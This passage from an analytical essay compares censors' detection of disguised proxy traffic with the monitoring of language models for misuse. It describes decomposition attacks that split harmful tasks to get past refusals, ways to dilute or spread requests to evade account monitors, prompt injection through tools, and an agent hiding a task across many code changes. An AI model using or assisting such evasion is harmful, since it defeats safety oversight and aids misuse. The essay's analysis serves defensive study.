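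The tunnelling tool meek sends real TLS, so it can't be identified from its first packet. Wang and colleagues trained decision trees on the sizes, directions and randomness of each connection's first 30 packets. A decision tree classifies a connection through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each of these trees needed 6 to 13 comparisons. The precision figures in the table are calculated using the formula above.

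| Tool | Disguise | Connections caught | False-positive rate | Precision at λ = 1,000 | Precision at λ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| obfs3 and obfs4 | Randomising | 100% | 0.2% | 33% | 0.05% |
| Format-transforming encryption | Mimicry | 100% | 0.003% | 97% | 3% |
| meek through Amazon | Tunnelling | 98% | 0.02% | 83% | 0.5% |
| meek through Google | Tunnelling | 98% | 0.006% | 94% | 1.6% |

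The results for meek probably overstate how well a censor would do, because the decision trees worked best on the networks and computers that their training data came from. Across all five tools, trees trained and tested in the same setting caught 99% of disguised connections, with 0.2% false positives. In a different setting, they caught as few as 52%, with up to 12% false positives. Replying to criticism on a Tor mailing list under the heading *Seeing through Network-Protocol Obfuscation*, Dyer (2015) agreed that accuracy had "plummeted" between datasets. He did not know whether a censor would need a separate classifier for each country, city or neighbourhood.

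Wang and colleagues suggested that a censor could probe the flagged servers, as China already did. The extra work would be manageable, since none of their networks had more than 54 flagged connections active in the same second. Philipp Winter, a critic on the mailing list, objected that probing doesn't work against obfs4 or meek. Dyer replied that a motivated censor might get hold of the addresses and keys that these tools give to their users. The calculation with two tests depends on this point, because the second test can confirm a flag only if it can recognise the disguise.

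### Counting alarms for each server

In their 2024 paper *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks*, Wails, Sullivan and colleagues repeated the decision-tree experiment. They added obfs4 connections to 54 million connections recorded on a campus Wi-Fi network over two weeks in 2022. One tree had a precision of 97% when half the connections were disguised. Its precision was 3% when there was one disguised connection per 1,000 legitimate ones, a ratio they still considered generous to the censor.

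The tree's mistakes were also concentrated in unusual traffic. It wrongly flagged 3% of all legitimate connections, but 13% of those that used none of the 1,000 most common ports (the numbers that identify different services on a machine). Because obfs4 doesn't resemble any well-known protocol, it is meant to hide in this unusual traffic.

A neural network that used packet sizes and directions did much better. It caught nearly every obfs4 connection and wrongly flagged 0.29% of the others. But if one connection in 1,000 used obfs4, only 26% of the connections it flagged would be obfs4. The researchers also adjusted a decision tree by hand to fit obfs4 more exactly. It then raised far fewer false alarms but caught only 47% of obfs4 connections, and it caught none after they made a small change to the protocol.

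They solved most of the problem by classifying servers instead of connections. A proxy's users keep returning to the same address, so a censor can count the connections to each server and the number that its classifier flags. For a proxy, the flagged share should be close to the classifier's true-positive rate. For an ordinary server, it should be close to the false-positive rate. The censor sets a threshold halfway between the two and waits until it has seen *m* connections, where

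*m* ≥ ln(4/α²) / (TPR − FPR)²

and α is the chance of error that it will accept for each server. If TPR is 0.96, FPR is 0.0005 and α is one in a million, *m* is 29.0 / 0.92, which rounds up to 32. The threshold is then 48%, so the censor blocks a server if the classifier flags at least 16 of the 32 connections.

The test data included about 411,000 servers. When the method judged each server by a single connection, it wrongly flagged more than 1,000 of them. After at most 38 connections per server, it wrongly flagged none and still identified all 15 of the researchers' own bridges. It needed only 14 bits of memory per server.

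Fifteen bridges are too few to show that the method catches everything. A method that missed 18% of bridges would still have about a 5% chance of finding all fifteen. The method also can't judge a server with too few connections, and most servers in the data had too few. A bridge with a handful of users might never reach the required number. Snowflake's volunteer proxies are hard to catch this way because they come and go, and Wails and colleagues recommend that other tools use short-lived servers too.

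The formula assumes that errors on the same server are independent, but they often aren't. In the earlier study by Wang and colleagues, 90% of the false alarms on TLS traffic involved just 685 servers. If a server's unusual settings trigger a false alarm on nearly every connection, counting more connections only adds evidence for the wrong conclusion. The problem was small in the 2024 data. For obfs4, the method wrongly flagged 2.4 servers per million at the recommended number of connections, against a target of one per million.

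### Servers that also behave like clients

Another way to combine connections is to look at what else a server does. Most servers wait for other machines to contact them, whereas a proxy also contacts websites on its users' behalf. In 2026, Almutairi, Harfoush and Viniotis tested this idea in *Server, Client, or Relay?* on a day of traffic from a Japanese internet backbone. They flagged any foreign server that received a connection from Japan and later opened one to a web server in Japan.

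The test flagged 96 of 414 known relays, or 23%. It also flagged 214 of 97,651 other servers, but a commercial database listed 35 of these as relays. That left 179 apparent false positives, a rate of 0.18%. Even with only 236 other servers per relay, the test raised nearly two false alarms for each known relay it found. With 1,000 per relay and the same rates, about 11% of flagged servers would be relays.

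Almutairi and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.5%, but a detector that never flagged anything would have classified 99.6% of the same servers correctly.

The full design has two more stages, one that selects companies known to rent out servers and one that scores the websites a suspected relay visits. Both might reduce false alarms, but the data did not allow a test of either. The known relays also used ordinary, undisguised protocols. The idea is still useful because better encryption between the user and the proxy does not hide the proxy's other connections. A proxy that sent its outgoing traffic from a second address would presumably avoid the test.

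### How many errors do censors accept?

In September 2025, more than 500 gigabytes of internal material leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that builds censorship equipment, and MESA Lab, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *Geedge & MESA Leak*, Wu calls it the largest leak in the history of China's firewall. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) examined the code of Geedge's main product, a firewall called the Tiangou Secure Gateway, in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*.

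MESA Lab's leaked reading notes on Xue and colleagues' study of handshakes inside proxy connections are weak evidence of how many false alarms the firewall itself would tolerate. The notes highlight false-positive rates below 0.6%, which Lantern's English summary presents as the note-taker's own estimate of what the firewall would accept. But the Chinese passage that Lantern quotes attributes the estimate to "the authors", apparently meaning the academics who wrote the paper, and they had relied on the outside estimate of the 2021 blocking rules.

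Other documents show that Geedge did try to limit mistakes. According to Lantern (2026), the company ran a separate test for wrongful blocking on its rules for a project in Myanmar before using them. According to another entry in Lantern's index, it rejected an effective rule against a social media app in the Chinese province of Fujian because the rule would also have blocked unrelated services.

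Still, the same entry mentions a mistake in June 2022, when a system blocked TikTok, the BBC, CNN and the *New York Times* because it had not yet learned to allow them. In 2023 someone reported that Geedge's software had misidentified ordinary visits to microsoft.com as use of a circumvention tool. Lantern found that the company closed the report in November 2024 with no confirmed fix. Lantern makes a circumvention tool itself, and a language model extracted at least the last of these entries from the leak. None of the entries gives a maximum acceptable false-positive rate.

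### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

Guards most need evidence from many exchanges when they face decomposition, because every request can look harmless on its own. Glukhov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that a filter which judges each answer separately can't prevent such attacks, because a user can assemble a forbidden answer from permitted ones.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much decomposition helps an attacker. They assumed the attacker can use a capable model with safeguards and a weaker model without them. The weaker model splits the task and combines the answers. The benefit, which they call uplift, is the attacker's success rate minus the weaker model's success rate on its own.

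Suitable test questions were hard to find. Internet searches or a weak model could answer most existing ones, so a capable model provided no uplift, and guarded models often didn't refuse the difficult ones. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 questions and kept only those that capable unguarded models agreed on, guarded models refused and weak models usually got wrong. Fifty multiple-choice biology questions remained, along with some on computer security.

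GPT-5 gave the right answer to 1% of the biology questions when asked directly. Established jailbreaks raised this to at most 19%, while the best version of decomposition reached 51%. Decomposition had less of an advantage on models that refused less often, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where it reached 66% and the best jailbreak reached 67%. Some of the right answers must have been lucky guesses, and choosing an answer from a list is easier than completing a real project. But the gap on GPT-5 suggests that better refusals will push attackers towards decomposition.

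The individual requests were hard to detect. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on pieces of decomposed questions. Training it on a fifth of the test prompts raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76. The comparison was demanding because the harmless prompts were also pieces of biology questions, which guarded models were willing to answer.

### Tracking an account

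A guard can monitor an account over time, much as a censor monitors a server. Small differences between honest and disguised messages add up, as the earlier divergence calculation showed, so even a weak classifier might eventually identify an attacker.

The simplest method is to have a language model read a user's most recent prompts together. An attacker can defeat this by sending enough harmless requests that the harmful ones are no longer among the most recent. Brown and colleagues instead selected the 30 most suspicious-looking prompts from each user, out of as many as 400. This raised the AUC of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. The smaller Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, presumably because it was less able to work out how the requests were related.

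Keeping the most suspicious prompts helps for the same reason that scoring short windows helps a perplexity filter. But an honest user's 30 most suspicious prompts also look worse the more that person uses the model. Brown and colleagues found that when attackers mixed in more harmless requests, false positives rose considerably for every classifier tested.

The formula for servers shows why this kind of dilution is effective. Suppose a classifier flags 60% of an attacker's harmful requests and 1% of honest ones. If every request from the attacker's account is harmful, the difference between the two rates is 0.59, and a guard that accepts a one-in-a-million chance of error needs 84 requests. If only one request in 50 is harmful, the classifier flags about 2.2% of the account's requests, the difference falls to 0.0118, and the guard needs about 208,000 requests. The formula is cautious, and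 a sharper calculation gives roughly 12,000, but an attacker could finish many projects within that number of requests.

Dilution is less of a problem for a censor than for someone monitoring a language model for attacks. Nearly all connections to a typical proxy are proxied, and its owner would have to attract a lot of ordinary traffic to change that. An attacker can dilute attacks on a language model with almost no effort by also asking it for harmless things such as dinner recipes.

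### Knowing when to raise the alarm

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on whole conversations with agents, which are models that use tools such as email and web browsers to carry out tasks. Their benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts includes 582 harmful tasks, each split into 3 to 13 requests, and similar harmless tasks for comparison. They tried 17 arrangements, which differed in how much of the conversation the monitor received and what it evaluated.

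A monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the user's overall intent had an AUC of 0.96 on decomposed tasks. It caught 96% of them at a false-positive rate of up to 10%. A 10% rate is far too high for ordinary traffic, because with 1,000 harmless conversations for each harmful one, fewer than 1% of the monitor's alarms would be real.

The same monitor was close to useless against prompt injection, with an AUC of 0.52. In these attacks, the harmful instruction arrives through a tool, for example in an email that the agent reads. Pramod and colleagues then told the monitor to judge the agent's actions instead of what people had written, and it reached AUCs of 0.95 for decomposition and 0.985 for injection. Output guards have a similar advantage, since an attacker can disguise a request more freely than the action needed to fulfil it.

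The monitors were much worse at timing. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. On decomposed tasks, the monitors managed this in only 14% to 50% of cases, mostly because they raised the alarm too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

An early alarm may be useful to a reviewer who can keep watching the conversation, but a system that responds by cutting off the user will sometimes do so before there is any good evidence. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused the first harmful step. A user who asks for something harmful and accepts a refusal may deserve some attention, but the agent did nothing wrong in these conversations.

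A single model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' actions and the tools' replies, so real conversations may be harder to judge. The main experiments also didn't include attackers who adapt to a monitor, and more context may not be enough to catch them. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over many changes to a program. Monitors that simply saw more of the history missed the task, and only one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

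### From test questions to real attacks

Brown and colleagues give two examples of decomposition outside the laboratory. In one, a man who set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had earlier asked ChatGPT a series of factual questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. In the other, people applying for remote jobs under false identities used language models for each step, such as writing cover letters and answering interview questions. Honest applicants make the same requests every day, and the company could see the fraud only when it compared many different sequences of requests.

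*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a larger operation. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese government used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The operators posed as employees of a legitimate security firm testing defences, and divided the attack into small technical tasks so that Claude would carry out each one without seeing its purpose.

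This cover was much better than SkypeMorph's imitation of Skype, because real security testers use the same techniques for the same immediate purposes. Anthropic says it detected the operators because the attack was sustained. Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. The company then spent about ten days tracing the operation and closing accounts.

The case supports monitoring beyond single exchanges, but some of the break-ins had already succeeded before enough evidence accumulated. Anthropic didn't disclose how many genuine security testers the monitoring flagged, so the case doesn't show how precise it was. A group that worked at a human pace from several accounts would have left a less obvious pattern.

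### New accounts, other models and honest specialists

Counting evidence for each account works only if an attacker keeps using the same one. Brown and colleagues assume that a company can trace all of a user's requests, even across separate conversations. If a guard waits for 32 requests before judging an account, an attacker who switches to a new account after every 30 will never reach the limit. Snowflake's short-lived proxies hinder censors in the same way. A company can make new accounts harder to open, or look for accounts that share payment details or send related requests. These measures also affect people with good reasons for wanting privacy, and a mistaken link could attach one person's record to another person.

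An attacker can also split a task among several AI companies. Each company would see only its own part, and even a complete record of one account might contain nothing harmful. Companies would have to share information about their customers' conversations to piece the task back together.

Attackers can do part of the work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the owner of a guarded model cannot monitor that part. In the attack that Brown and colleagues studied, the most revealing steps are splitting the task and combining the answers, and both take place on the attacker's own computer. As open-weight models improve, attackers will gain less uplift from a guarded model, and its owner will be able to prevent less misuse by monitoring accounts.

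Account monitoring means that a company keeps and analyses more of what honest users write. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Keeping only the 30 most suspicious prompts reduces the amount of stored text, but those may be the prompts a user would least want a stranger to read. The system Kovacs reported on looks for misuse while conversations stay in the customer's own cloud, which solves part of this problem for businesses.

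Combining evidence also does the most harm to specialists. A toxicologist or security engineer may set off the same false alarm every week because the work itself looks suspicious to the classifier. Like the 685 servers responsible for most of the false alarms on TLS traffic, such a person looks more suspicious the longer they are monitored, and a guard that treats each alarm as new evidence will eventually rate them as almost certainly an attacker. To avoid this, the guard has to account for what is normal in that person's work, which means accepting a claim about their profession that an attacker could also make.
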